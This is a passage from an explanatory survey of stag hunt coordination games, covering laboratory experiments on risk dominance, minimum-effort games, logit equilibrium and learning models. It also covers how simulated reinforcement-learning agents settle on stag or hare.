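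| Hare pays against stag | Hare pays against hare | People | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 | Lowest and highest session, round 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 93 | 27 | 128 | 75% | 71% | 38% to 100% |
| 89 | 44 | 64 | 70% | 55% | 13% to 88% |
| 85 | 60 | 128 | 72% | 55% | 25% to 100% |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0% to 50% |
| 78 | 89 | 64 | 53% | 31% | 0% to 75% |

Stag hunting becomes less common down the table, as hares become safer and joint hare becomes almost as good as joint stag. These two things change together, so we cannot tell from the data which one matters. Stag hunting is also less common in the fourth row than this pattern suggests. The 80 people in that row, who include Cooper's, met each partner at most twice, whereas people in the other rows played 75 rounds in groups of eight and met each partner ten or eleven times. Dal Bó and colleagues found that, among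 games with this threshold, stag was more common where pairs met more often.

### Eight experiments pooled

Dal Bó and colleagues gathered data from eight experiments, with 18 treatments, 90 sessions and 970 people in total. They included only two-action stag hunts in which people could not communicate beforehand and changed partners between rounds. They compared round 1 with round 8, the last round that every experiment reached.

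Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicted the outcome reliably. In both treatments where stag was risk-dominant, nearly everyone hunted it by round 8. Where the basin of stag was between 0.1 and 0.5, the share hunting it ranged from 0% to 90%. Individual sessions differed even more. In the games with the same losses as the hare-3 game, where hare is risk-dominant, nobody hunted stag by round 8 in some sessions and everybody did in others. This variation helps explain why Cooper and his co-authors concluded that "coordination failures always occur", while Schmidt and colleagues later found people choosing the payoff-dominant action "more often than not".

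In round 8, the size of the basin predicted stag choices better than risk dominance did. A basin larger by 0.1 was associated with a stag share about 18 percentage points higher, and risk dominance made no difference once basin size was taken into account. In round 1, risk dominance mattered and the basin had no clear effect of its own. People seem to learn how risky stag is through experience.

In 72% of the pooled treatments, the basin is between 1/5 and 1/3, and stag is risk-dominant in only two treatments. Dal Bó and colleagues ran their own experiment because of this gap.

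### Sixteen games at once

In each of 15 rounds, each of 70 Brown University students played sixteen stag hunts on one screen with one partner, whom they never met again. Joint stag always paid 90 points and joint hare 60. A lone stag hunter got 10, 20, 30 or 40, and a hare hunter whose partner hunted the stag got 25, 45, 65 or 85. Stag's basin of attraction ranged from 0.09 to 0.77, and stag was risk-dominant in half of the games. At the end, students earned $35 per 100 points for one game that the computer picked from one round.

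The first number in each cell is the percentage of players who hunted the stag in round 15. The second is the logit QRE at a precision of λ = 0.05 per point.

| Hare hunter's payoff against stag | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | Gets 30 | Gets 20 | Gets 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 | 50 / 37 | 21 / 26 | 11 / 16 | 9 / 10 |
| 65 | 84 / 57 | 36 / 40 | 20 / 21 | 10 / 11 |
| 45 | 96 / 86 | 80 / 84 | 40 / 81 | 19 / 13 |
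| 25 | 97 / 96 | 96 / 95 | 91 / 95 | 57 / 95 |

Across all the games, 61% of choices were stag in round 1 and 51% in round 15. Most people chose stag in 11 of the games at first and in 7 at the end. The size of stag's basin of attraction hardly mattered when hare was risk-dominant, but when stag was risk-dominant, people chose stag much more often in games where its basin was larger.

Risk dominance was clearly a poor predictor in some games. When a lone stag hunter got 20 and a hare hunter got 45 against stag, stag's basin of attraction was 0.53, so stag was risk-dominant, but only 40% of subjects hunted it. When those payoffs were 40 and 85, the basin was 0.2, so hare was risk-dominant, but 50% hunted stag.

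The logit figures come close to the kind of test that Haile and colleagues asked for, in which one distribution of shocks has to account for many games. A single value of λ, chosen to fit the data, predicts a share within about ten points of the observed one in twelve of the sixteen games. At that value each game has only one logit equilibrium, so the fit does not depend on a rule for choosing between equilibria.

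Logit's predictions are furthest off in the two games where stag is only narrowly risk-dominant and hunting it alone is costly. In both, people hunted the stag far less often than logit predicts. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 25, one session ended with more than 90% hunting the stag and another with less than 20%, so the average is misleading and no single equilibrium can describe both sessions. However, a small increase in precision, to λ = 0.06, gives this game a second stable equilibrium with a stag share of about 8%, so a session's history can then affect which equilibrium it reaches.

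Dal Bó and colleagues also gave two of the games to new groups who played only one game per round, and these groups hunted the stag more often. In one of the two games, which had a basin of 0.38, 20% had hunted the stag by round 15 when it was one of sixteen games. When it was the only game, the stag share rose with experience and reached high levels. A model with one λ and the payoffs of a single game cannot account for this difference, because the payoffs are the same in both settings.

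Dal Bó and colleagues first suspected that sixteen games were harder to think about. But giving other groups one game with five actions instead of two made little difference, which counts against extra options being the cause. They found better support for spillovers between games. In round 1, people hunted the stag more often in a game if the games next to it on the screen had large basins. The effect was similar in the last round but too noisy to be statistically significant.

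### Does dislike of risk explain hare hunting?

Dal Bó and colleagues used a lottery method that Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had introduced in 1979. Another 70 students played the same sixteen games, but their points were the percentage chance of winning $35. Someone who earned 60 points in the selected game had a 60% chance of the prize and otherwise won nothing. With only two possible prizes, people who maximise expected utility want the highest chance of winning the larger one, so the method should make them risk-neutral in points, however much they dislike risk in money.

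If risk aversion over money keeps people from choosing stag, lottery payoffs should make them choose it more often. Play under the lottery differed significantly from play for money in three of the sixteen games in round 1, and in none in round 15. Three of the eight pooled experiments, including Cooper's, had also used lottery payoffs, and their stag shares were no different from those in the other five once the games' payoffs were taken into account.

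This is a problem for any account in which τ, the risk-aversion parameter, describes how people value money. It is less of a problem for the other interpretation of RQE, in which an imagined adversary represents a player's distrust of their own forecast, because a hunter who fears having misjudged the partner will still discount the stag when its payoff is a chance of winning $35.

Economists disagree about whether lottery payoffs make people risk-neutral. The method relies on people combining the probability that their partner hunts the stag with the probability that the lottery pays, without over- or underweighting the result. In 1999, Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink reported that people choosing between gambles were further from risk neutrality with lottery payoffs than with money. Glenn Harrison and two co-authors reported in 2013 that the method moved people towards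 risk neutrality. If it failed at Brown, both groups of students may have been equally risk-averse. The comparison is also imprecise in the later rounds. The estimated effect of the lottery in round 15 is zero, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way.

One experiment did find a link with risk attitudes. In *How large looms the ghost of the past* (Al-Ubaydli, 2009), seven people chose simultaneously between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. The stag paid $5 if most of the group hunted it and $1 if not, while the hare always paid $3. These are the hare-2 payoffs plus a dollar, with the majority of the group in place of the partner. Afterwards, each person chose one gamble from each of twenty pairs. Al-Ubaydli used these choices to estimate r in the utility function x^r, where r = 1 is risk-neutral and lower values are risk-averse. The average was 0.62. In the groups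 made up only of people, those who hunted the hare in the first round averaged 0.52, and those who hunted the stag averaged 0.67.

That gap is statistically significant, but risk aversion of this kind is too weak to explain it. Someone with r = 0.52 should hunt the stag if they think the chance that most others will is above 59%. With r = 0.67 the threshold is 56%. Few people hold beliefs between these thresholds. The gamble choices may instead reflect general boldness or confidence in other people, which would also lead someone to hunt the stag. The calculation also makes the lottery result less surprising. Even the average r of 0.62 moves the threshold only from 50% to 57%, so removing risk aversion over money should not change play much.

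### When the payoffs keep changing

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's argument about hunters with slightly inaccurate estimates of a hare's value is the basis of their theory of global games, which they set out in full in 1993. In a global game, the payoffs are random and each player sees them with a small private error. As before, the theory predicts the risk-dominant choice, which here means hunting the stag only if a hare is worth less than half of one hunter's share of the stag.

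Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio published an experiment in 2000 in which the payoffs changed but everybody saw them exactly. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated it with twelve groups of eight people. In each of 75 rounds, a share in the stag was worth 370 points, a lone stag hunter got nothing, and the computer drew the value of a hare evenly from 1 to 369. The computer also added a varying bonus to all payoffs and shuffled the position of the actions on the screen, so that people couldn't keep pressing the button that had worked before.

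In the first 15 rounds, people hunted the stag 85% of the time. In the last 15, eight of the twelve groups hunted it at least 80% of the time, and four of these always did. No group settled on risk dominance, which would have meant taking the hare whenever it was worth more than 185. In Cooper's 1992 experiment, by contrast, the payoffs stayed the same in every round and stag hunting nearly disappeared.

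Public information doesn't seem to explain the difference. The argument for risk dominance requires private errors, but a 2018 experiment that ran the private and public versions side by side found little difference between them. Theory predicted that people with private errors would switch to hares when a hare's value reached 300, while efficient play meant switching at 500. Individual switching points ranged from 289 to 511 with private errors and from 344 to 504 with public information. About one person in five used a cutoff of exactly 500. In another global-game experiment, people moved towards the efficient choice as their private information became more accurate, although theory predicts that they would approach the risk-dominant one.

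These results suggest that people do not follow the theory's chain of reasoning. A simpler possibility is that they treat all the rounds as one game. Suppose a share in the stag is worth 4, the value of a hare varies evenly between 0 and 4, and everybody hunts the stag when a hare is worth less than 3.4. Partners then hunt the stag in 85% of rounds. Someone who judges the stag by this overall rate values it at 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 and has no reason to change the cutoff. The same is true of any other cutoff, so the group keeps the one it started with. With private errors, someone who looked only at rounds in which the hare was worth about 3.4 would see partners hunt the stag only half the time, and would lower the cutoff.

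This fits what the 2018 experimenters concluded from people's written explanations. Many people were optimistic at first, and the groups that ended with low cutoffs were those in which many people had started with low ones.

Varying the payoffs is not enough to produce efficient play, though. The Brown students also saw many different games, and they chose stag less often than people who played only one. They saw all sixteen games side by side, which makes it easy to choose differently in each, and they never met a partner twice, whereas Rankin's design kept the same eight people together for 75 rounds. No experiment described here has varied these features one at a time.

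### Accidents of history and differences between people

A group may take hares in every round because its history has left it stuck there, or because its members are cautious and would do so whatever its history. Models in which rare mistakes decide the outcome give the first explanation. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm it, since groups almost always repeated whatever the majority did in the first round, but a cautious group that started with hares would do the same.

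Al-Ubaydli separated the two by choosing the history at random. In some groups of seven, four of the players were computers. All four made the same randomly picked choice in the first two rounds, so they determined the majority in both. The three people knew these rules. The computers then left, and the three people played a final round.

After two rounds of stag, all nine groups kept hunting stag. After two rounds of hare, seven of ten groups switched to stag and three kept hunting hare. Two rounds of stag rather than hare therefore raised the chance of ending on stag by 30 percentage points, although with so few groups this is only weakly significant (p = 0.08). In groups made up entirely of people, the effect appeared to be 100 points, because every group of three from a stag-hunting majority stayed with stag and every one from a hare-hunting majority stayed with hare.

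Al-Ubaydli concludes that naturally occurring histories exaggerate the effect of history more than threefold, partly because cautious people create bad histories and then stay cautious. The treatments also differ in that human players' choices, unlike a computer's random choices, are evidence about what those players will do next. Part of the 70-point gap may therefore come from people learning about their partners, which is also an effect of history.

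People seem to differ in lasting ways. Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025), in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, had over 600 people play seven stag hunts and scored their willingness to choose stag. They then played a longer game in which pairs could invest in a joint project that paid off only if both took part. Pairs reached full efficiency 43% of the time, and a pair whose average score was one standard deviation higher did so about 7 percentage points more often. The ability to read other people's feelings had a similar effect, at 5 points, while fluid intelligence had a weak one.

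### A bonus that should make no difference

An experiment by Kendall, published in 2022, amounts to a test of best-reply invariance, because its two games differ only in a bonus that depends on what the other player does. Apart from a fixed amount added to every payoff, the games were:

| | Stag against stag | Stag against hare | Hare against stag | Hare against hare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
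| Small-prize game | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Large-prize game | 84 | 0 | 73 | 13 |

The large-prize game adds 70 to a player's payoff in the small-prize game whenever the partner hunts the stag. In both games, a player who switches alone loses 11 from joint stag and 13 from joint hare. The games also have the same basin of attraction, optimisation premium and relative safety of the hare. Their logit QRE is the same at every value of λ because stag's advantage over hare is the same for any belief about the partner.

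In the first round, 64% of people chose stag in the small-prize game and 81% did in the large-prize game. By round 75, the shares were 50% and 88%. The later figures are uncertain because each game had only four sessions, and in the small-prize game one session ended with everyone choosing stag and another with almost everyone choosing hare. The first-round gap is based on 64 people per game and does not depend on how the sessions developed.

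The bonus may work as a signal. When joint stag pays 71 more than joint hare, it stands out as the outcome to aim for, and each player can expect the other to notice. This is the old argument for payoff dominance, except that the size of the advantage also matters. Alternatively, some players may hunt the stag because they care about their partners, since doing so in the large-prize game gives the partner 70 more. Both explanations conflict with models in which people respond only to differences between their own payoffs.

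Silva proposes a measure that combines the attraction of joint stag with the safety of hare. Rescale the payoffs so that joint stag is worth 1 and a lone stag hunter gets 0, and let α and β be a hare's value against hare and against stag. The relative salience of stag is

[e / (e + e^α)] / [e^α / (e^α + e^(1−β))].

The ratio's numerator is a logit comparison of the two equilibria's payoffs, and its denominator is a logit comparison of a player's losses from deviating from each. Stag should be the more likely choice when the ratio is above 1. The ratio is 0.90 in the hare-3 game and 1.24 in the hare-2 game, and it is 0.97 and 1.38 in Kendall's games.

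Silva tested relative salience on ten experiments with 33 games, 182 sessions and about 2,500 people. The average share of stag choices across sessions fell from 61% in the first round to 37% in the last. An increase of 0.1 in relative salience was associated with a stag share about 4 percentage points higher in the first round and 8 points higher in the last. In the last round, it was the only measure that remained statistically significant when Silva also included the basin, the optimisation premium and the relative safety of hare. Most people chose hare when relative salience was below 1, but most kept choosing stag only when it exceeded about 1.15.

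The choice of games favours relative salience in this comparison. Silva included only games in which hare was at least as good as stag against a 50-50 partner, so the basin of stag was never above one half. In Dal Bó and colleagues' sixteen games, the basin mattered little below one half and a great deal above it, so Silva's sample leaves out the range where the basin mattered most. Adding all the rival measures to relative salience also improves the statistical fit only slightly, so the data do not clearly distinguish it from a rule that combines gain and safety in some other way.

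## Laboratory games with many effort levels

A stag hunter either joins the hunt or stays away, but people who work together can also make half an effort. In the minimum-effort game, each of n players chooses an effort from a range and earns

lowest effort in the group − c × own effort,

where the unit cost c is between 0 and 1. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes it as a stag hunt in which hunters divide their time between the stag and rabbits, and the least committed hunter sets the chance of success.

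Every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium, although all players prefer the equilibria with higher effort. A player who raises effort by one unit above the common level loses c and gains nothing, because the minimum stays the same. A player who lowers effort by one unit saves c but loses 1, because the minimum falls by 1. Both deviations reduce the player's payoff for any c between 0 and 1 and any number of players, so Nash equilibrium predicts that changing c within this range or changing the number of players has no effect.

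With two players and two effort levels one unit apart, the game is a stag hunt. A player loses c by raising effort alone and 1 − c by lowering it alone, so the threshold belief is c. A cost of 3/4 gives the hare-3 game with all payoffs divided by 4 (after adding a constant), and a cost of 1/2 gives the hare-2 game. In larger groups, high effort is the better choice only if the chance that everyone else chooses it is above c. With 15 players and a cost of 1/2, each of the other 14 must be at least 95% likely to choose it.

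### Large groups and pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students choose whole numbers from 1 to 7. Each student earned 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number, plus 60 cents, which amounts to a unit cost of 1/2. Each student earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10.

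In the first round, 31% of students chose 7 and 2% chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest number chosen was 1 in all seven sessions, and by the tenth round 72% of students chose 1.

The students understood the payoffs. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% chose 1 within five rounds, even though the same students had just coordinated on 7.

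Pairs with the same payoffs did much better if they stayed together. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, reports that 12 of the 14 fixed pairs reached joint 7, and collects the results of this and later experiments:

| Group size | Groups | Lowest effort is 7 in round 5 | Lowest effort is 1 in round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
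| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

When the students in the 1990 experiment changed partners every round, their efforts showed no clear trend, so group size alone does not explain the success of fixed pairs. Someone with a permanent partner can choose 7 for a few rounds to show that it is safe, and then profit from the partner's response. If partners change every round, most of that benefit goes to somebody else.

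### Stochastic potential

To explain why cost and group size matter, theorists have used a potential function. This is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes their action. For the minimum-effort game it is

V = lowest effort − c × (sum of everyone's efforts).

If one player raises their effort, the others' costs stay the same, so the potential V and that player's payoff change by the same amount. When all n players choose the same effort e, V = (1 − nc)e. For two players this is (1 − 2c)e, so the highest effort maximises V if c is below 1/2, and the lowest does if c is above 1/2.

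Risk dominance gives the same answer in the two-effort version, because it compares the losses c and 1 − c. In larger groups, potential favours high effort only if c is below 1/n. For three players the cutoff is 1/3, the same as in the noisy-estimate argument, where three hunters switched from a stag worth 4 to hares once a hare was worth 4/3. In van Huyck and colleagues' large groups, nc was 7 or 8, and effort collapsed to the lowest level, as potential predicts when nc is above 1.

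Maximising the potential V predicts that everybody chooses exactly the same effort, which real players rarely do. Stochastic potential is the average of V plus 1/λ times the entropy of each player's choices. In *Minimum-effort coordination games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001) proved that when effort can take any value in a range, the game has only one logit equilibrium, which maximises stochastic potential.

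The equation for the logit equilibrium of two players is short. Let F(e) be the probability that the partner's effort is at most e, and f(e) its density. A little more effort raises the minimum only if the partner is working harder, which has probability 1 − F(e), and it always costs c. Expected payoff therefore rises at the rate 1 − F(e) − c. The logit rule makes the density proportional to e raised to λ times expected payoff, so

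f′(e) = λ f(e) (1 − F(e) − c).

Now integrate both sides over the whole range of efforts. The left side becomes the density at the top minus the density at the bottom. On the right, 1 − F averages 1/2, because a player and a partner with the same distribution are equally likely to be the one who works harder. Hence

f(highest effort) − f(lowest effort) = λ(1/2 − c).

Choices cluster at the highest effort levels when c is below 1/2 and at the lowest when c is above 1/2. When c is exactly 1/2, the distribution of choices is symmetric and peaks in the middle.

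The same reasoning explains why there is only one equilibrium. Suppose both players choose efforts close to 150 and the unit cost is 3/4. A partner is above 150 about half the time, so a small cut in effort saves 3/4 per unit and loses only about 1/2 on average. Both players cut, and the argument applies again at 149. Precise players can stay at the high effort when there are two levels, because the only cut available is a large one, but with many levels they move down in small steps. No rule about where they start is necessary in the model.

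Players can reach this equilibrium without calculating it. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, the same three economists modeled players who keep adjusting their decisions toward higher payoffs, with normally distributed errors. They found that this process is stable in every game with a potential function and that its steady state is a logit equilibrium.

### A test with cheap and expensive effort

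Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, tested these predictions by changing only the unit cost. University of Virginia students chose any effort from 110 to 170 and earned the game's payoff in cents. They changed partners at random for ten rounds. The unit cost was 1/4 in three sessions of ten students and 3/4 in three others.

All sessions started near the middle of the range, and first-round choices did not differ significantly between the two costs. A clear gap had appeared by the fifth round. In the last three rounds, every choice was above 140 when the cost of effort was low, and almost every choice was below 140 when it was high. The averages were 159 and 126.

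Neither Nash equilibrium nor a theory in which people match their last partner's effort can explain this gap, because matching is the best reply to a known effort at either cost.

Goeree and Holt estimated the noise level 1/λ from these last rounds at 7.4 cents, with a standard error of 0.5, so λ is about 0.135 when payoffs are measured in cents. The logit equilibrium then has average efforts of 154 and 126. One parameter fits both treatments well, but it was chosen to fit them. The harder test was to use the same value in three-person games, including a median-effort game, in which the middle effort replaces the lowest one in the payoff.

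| Three-person game | Unit cost | Predicted average | Observed in the last rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 154 | Stuck at 170 after round 7 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 129 | Close to the prediction |
| Median | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Median | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Median | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The model predicts the ordering correctly and some of the averages closely. Its worst errors are where people's choices reached or came close to an end of the range. A logit player with a fixed λ keeps making mistakes, so the model cannot produce a group in which everybody chooses 170.

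The estimate also fits van Huyck and colleagues' large groups surprisingly well. With 15 people, the chance that all the others choose 2 or more is almost zero, so each extra unit of effort costs 10 cents. At a noise level of 7.4 cents, each effort level should be e^(−10/7.4) = 0.26 times as common as the one below it. This predicts that 74% of choices will be 1, compared with the 72% of students who chose 1 by round ten.

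But the same calculation fails badly when effort is free. Choosing 7 can then never hurt, though it helps only if all the others choose high numbers, so a noisy player has little to gain from it. In the logit equilibrium fewer than one in five choose 7, whereas 96% of the students did. People apparently recognise an action that can never leave them worse off, and the logit rule gives such actions no special weight.

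λ is also hard to compare between laboratories. The best-fitting λ for the sixteen stag hunts at Brown was 0.05 per point, and a point was worth 35 cents if the computer picked that choice for payment. Using that value, λ at Brown is almost a hundred times lower than at Virginia. But the computer picked only one choice in 240, and using the average value of a point, λ at Brown is about two and a half times higher than at Virginia. Whether the two groups were similarly precise depends on which of these values people respond to.

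### Where a group starts

Logit equilibrium says nothing about how a particular group gets to its final effort. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, puts this process at the centre. In this model, people begin with different beliefs about what others will do, and after each round they adjust:

new effort = (1 − β) × own last effort + β × last group result + a random term.

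The group result is the minimum or median effort, depending on the game. The random term reflects players' different interpretations of what they have seen. It shrinks as they learn to predict each other, and eventually the group settles on one effort level.

Without the random term, the lowest effort in a group could never fall. The person at the minimum would stay there and the others would move down towards it without passing it. In the 1990 experiment it fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it could have. The randomness matters because the minimum picks out whoever errs furthest on the low side. Among 15 people, the lowest effort is on average 1.74 standard deviations below the mean. If efforts have a standard deviation of 1.5, the minimum is about 2.6 below the mean, and a group that moves a quarter of the way towards it lowers its average by 0.65 in one round. Crawford estimates an average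 starting effort of 5.45 and β = 0.25 for the large groups. Adding up the drift over all rounds, with standard deviations that sum to at least 10, gives a final effort of at most

5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10 = 1.1.

Crawford compares this to a faculty meeting that can't begin until everyone has arrived. Nobody wants to wait, so people come a little later each time, until the meeting starts at an hour that nobody likes.

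The median has no such drift, because high and low errors cancel out. In a 1991 experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, people played in groups of nine with payoffs that depended on the group's median effort, and all twelve groups ended at the median of their first round. Crawford's model attributes between 46% and 81% of the variation in final medians to the first round, depending on the payoffs, which suggests that the uniform result was partly luck. Models in which people keep making mistakes at a constant rate don't explain why each group stayed where it began, because Crawford finds that they leave every effort level possible in the long run in the median games.

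Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, point out that the median game also penalised people by the square of their distance from the median, so the steep losses may explain part of the difference between the two games.

Crawford's account can also explain the effect of cost. The best reply to a random partner is to raise effort until the chance that the partner is working harder falls to c. That effort is the 25th percentile of the population's efforts when c is 3/4 and the 75th percentile when c is 1/4. People who aim for these points will drift down in the first case and up in the second, as the Virginia students did. The cost effect is therefore evidence against Nash equilibrium as a complete theory, but it does not favour logit over learning.

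Differences between groups in the same game favour learning. One of the high-cost sessions at Virginia started lower than the others and finished at 112, while the other two finished at 131 and 135. Goeree and Holt acknowledge that equilibrium models miss this dependence on history. Weber's experiment tests it more directly by deliberately varying the history. Five groups that started with 12 people all fell to a minimum of 1. Other groups grew from two people to 12, and several of them kept a higher minimum, in some cases 7, when each newcomer had seen the results of earlier rounds. Groups whose newcomers had not seen them fell to 1. Payoffs and final group size were the same throughout, so a single logit equilibrium cannot account for these results.

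But logit equilibrium can make predictions in advance that Crawford's model cannot. A single noise estimate from games played in pairs gave roughly correct average efforts for new payoffs and group sizes. Crawford estimates starting beliefs, adjustment speeds and randomness separately for each treatment, using the data that the model is meant to explain, and argues that theory alone can't supply them. It is also unclear whether randomness always disappears. In two 20-round sessions run by Goeree and Holt, average efforts stopped moving towards the ends of the range after round 6 or 7.

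### Is failure the normal outcome?

The collapse of large groups became one of the best-known results in experimental economics, and many economists concluded that coordination failure is common. Devetag and Ortmann reviewed later experiments and concluded that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it.

They do not dispute the original result, which many other laboratories have reproduced with groups of 6 to 14 people. They argue that many changes to the design prevent it. Fixed partners, smaller groups, lower effort costs and more rounds with smaller stakes all help, as do messages before play, even when they are free to send. In one version of the median game, 18 people bid each round for nine places. All eight groups bid so much that players could recover their bids only if everyone chose 7, and everyone then did. All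 six groups that played the same game without an auction had settled on a worse outcome.

Devetag and Ortmann argue that the changes that reduce coordination failure also make the laboratory more like ordinary life, where colleagues talk, watch each other and meet again. This is plausible, but a list of successful remedies does not show how often people have access to them. Counting experiments wouldn't show it either, because researchers who set out to cure coordination failure choose designs that might do so. Devetag and Ortmann acknowledge that existing experiments cannot settle how widespread failure is and that few have tried to match real conditions.

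The survey covers factors that the two models leave out, such as communication before the game. The stochastic potential model has no way to represent it, and Crawford's model would have to treat it as a change in starting beliefs. However, the survey does not give the group size or effort cost at which communication becomes necessary. For people who meet at random and cannot communicate, the stochastic potential model roughly predicts coordination problems when the number of players times the unit cost of effort is above 1.

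## Simulated learning agents

Programmers can train the same two software agents thousands of times and change a single payoff between runs, which experimenters cannot do with people. Most such agents learn by reinforcement, meaning that they try actions and repeat those that earned high rewards. The simplest are independent learners, which treat their partner as part of the environment and ignore that it is learning too.

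### Why independent learners drift to hare

A new agent has not yet learned to prefer either action, so it starts by choosing almost at random. In the hare-3 game, its partner then gets an average payoff of 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Both agents learn to hunt the stag less often, which lowers the average payoff from stag further.

Agents that start bolder can escape this. Suppose each agent begins with a probability of hunting stag drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It changes this probability at a speed proportional to stag's payoff advantage, which is 4p − 3 when the partner's probability is p. If the two probabilities are p₁ and p₂, their sum changes in proportion to 4(p₁ + p₂) − 6. The sum grows if it starts above 1.5 and shrinks if it starts below, so only one eighth of all pairs reach joint stag. The table repeats the calculation for other hare values.

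| Value of a hare | Threshold belief | Pairs that reach joint stag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 87.5% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.5% |

Agents that all start close to 50-50 between stag and hare reach joint stag if a hare is worth less than 2 and joint hare if it is worth more. In each case, this is the risk-dominant outcome.

Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Paranoia* that a partner's randomness does the most damage near the threshold belief, because stag's advantage there is close to zero while its payoff still varies widely. If the partner hunts the stag 80% of the time in the hare-3 game, stag's average payoff is only 0.2 higher than hare's, but its standard deviation is 1.6. An agent would need about 64 rounds for the typical error in its estimate to shrink to the size of the advantage. Before then, a few failed hunts in a row can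 easily outweigh that advantage.

Exploration also means that the partner must choose stag more often when it isn't exploring. If it picks an action at random in a tenth of rounds, it has to choose stag in 78% of the others to reach 75% overall. Ganguly and colleagues argue that such exploration makes an agent just above the threshold lose its margin exponentially and then switch to hare permanently. This is plausible for agents close to the threshold. Well above it, stag's higher average payoff pushes an agent back towards stag, so a pair that has settled on joint stag can tolerate a lot of exploration.

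### Changing what agents want, or what they practise on

In 2017, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer proposed an early remedy, making agents care about their partners' rewards. They found that making just one agent prosocial in this way raised a group's chance of reaching the good outcome. The result also held in more complex games, including some in which agents learned from raw pixels.

This works in the hare-3 game because a prosocial agent, one that maximises the average of both payoffs, needs less confidence that its partner will hunt the stag. If the partner does so with probability p, hunting the stag too raises the average by 4p − 1.5 relative to hunting hare, so the agent's threshold belief falls from 3/4 to 3/8. With the random starts used above, the share of pairs that reach joint stag rises from 12.5% to 38% with one prosocial agent, and to 72% with two. One is not always enough,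 because if both agents start at exactly 50-50, the selfish one moves towards hare faster than the prosocial one moves towards stag, and the pair ends on joint hare.

Zhenggang Tang and co-authors kept the agents selfish and varied the game's rewards instead. In their 2021 method, reward randomisation, agents practise on copies of a game with randomly drawn rewards. The programmers then test the resulting strategies in the original game and continue training the best one. In the hare-3 game, for example, a pair that practised with hares worth 1 would learn to hunt the stag, and would have no reason to stop when the value of a hare returned to 3.

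One test game was a stag hunt on a grid. Two agents earned 5 each for catching a monster together, an agent that met it alone lost 2, and an apple was always worth 2. Standard learning methods always converged to the worse equilibrium in games of this type, even with advanced exploration techniques. Reward randomisation found the better equilibrium and discovered several distinct strategies in Agar.io, a commercial online game.

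### Risk-averse agents on a grid

Both remedies aim to get agents to choose the stag, but according to RQE theory, risk aversion should push them towards the hare. Gonzales and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026 with pairs of agents on a 9×9 grid, with hares next to the starting points and stags in the four corners. An agent picks up an animal by walking over it and can swap it for the other kind.

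When two agents stand next to each other and both carry something, either can trigger the payoffs of the hare-2 game. The agents then return to a starting point with empty hands. An episode lasts 75 steps, so a pair can play several rounds.

A single algorithm learns for both of these agents. It estimates the long-run value of every combination of their moves and adds a bonus to combinations it has rarely tried. At each step, it treats the estimates as payoffs in a small one-shot game, solves the game for an equilibrium and has the agents play it. The versions compared compute a Nash equilibrium, a risk-neutral QRE, or an RQE with one of several degrees of risk aversion. Each version trained for 5,000 episodes.

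In self-play, where agents face the partner they trained with, the less risk-averse RQE agents learned to hunt stags and earned a team return near 60 per episode. The strongly risk-averse RQE agents settled on hares and earned about 20. The Nash and risk-neutral agents also converged on stags, with returns between those two.

The choice of animal accounts for only part of the gap between returns of 60 and 20. A joint stag pays the team 8 and a joint hare pays it 4, so choosing hares instead of stags should halve the return, but it fell by two thirds. A return of 60 means about 7.5 joint stags per episode, or one every 10 steps, while a return of 20 means 5 joint hares, or one every 15 steps, even though hares are closer. The strongly risk-averse agents were therefore also slower to complete a round, for reasons unrelated to the stag hunt's payoffs.

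#### A reversed parameter

The paper defines its risk parameter so that larger values mean more risk aversion, but in the reported experiment larger values lead agents to hunt stags. The noise parameter also seems to be reversed. The paper defines it as a precision, so larger values should mean less noise, and sets it to 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table of settings. Even at 0.1, an agent choosing between two moves would take one worth 4 more than the other only 60% of the time, which is too erratic to complete a joint stag hunt every 10 steps.

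The most likely explanation is that the experiment used the reciprocals of both parameters. The precision would then be 10 or 20, and risk aversion would be at most 2 for the agents that reached stag and at least 20 for those that settled on hare. If so, the experiment agrees well with the one-shot theory, in which players almost stop hunting stag once their risk aversion is as large as their precision. But this is a reconstruction, and the text and the table also differ on which risk levels the researchers tried and how often the agents updated their estimates.

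#### One run per setting

The researchers trained all the agents with a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a run. They averaged the tests with disturbed partners over 200 episodes, but these episodes show only how much one trained pair varies, not whether a second pair trained the same way would also choose stags.

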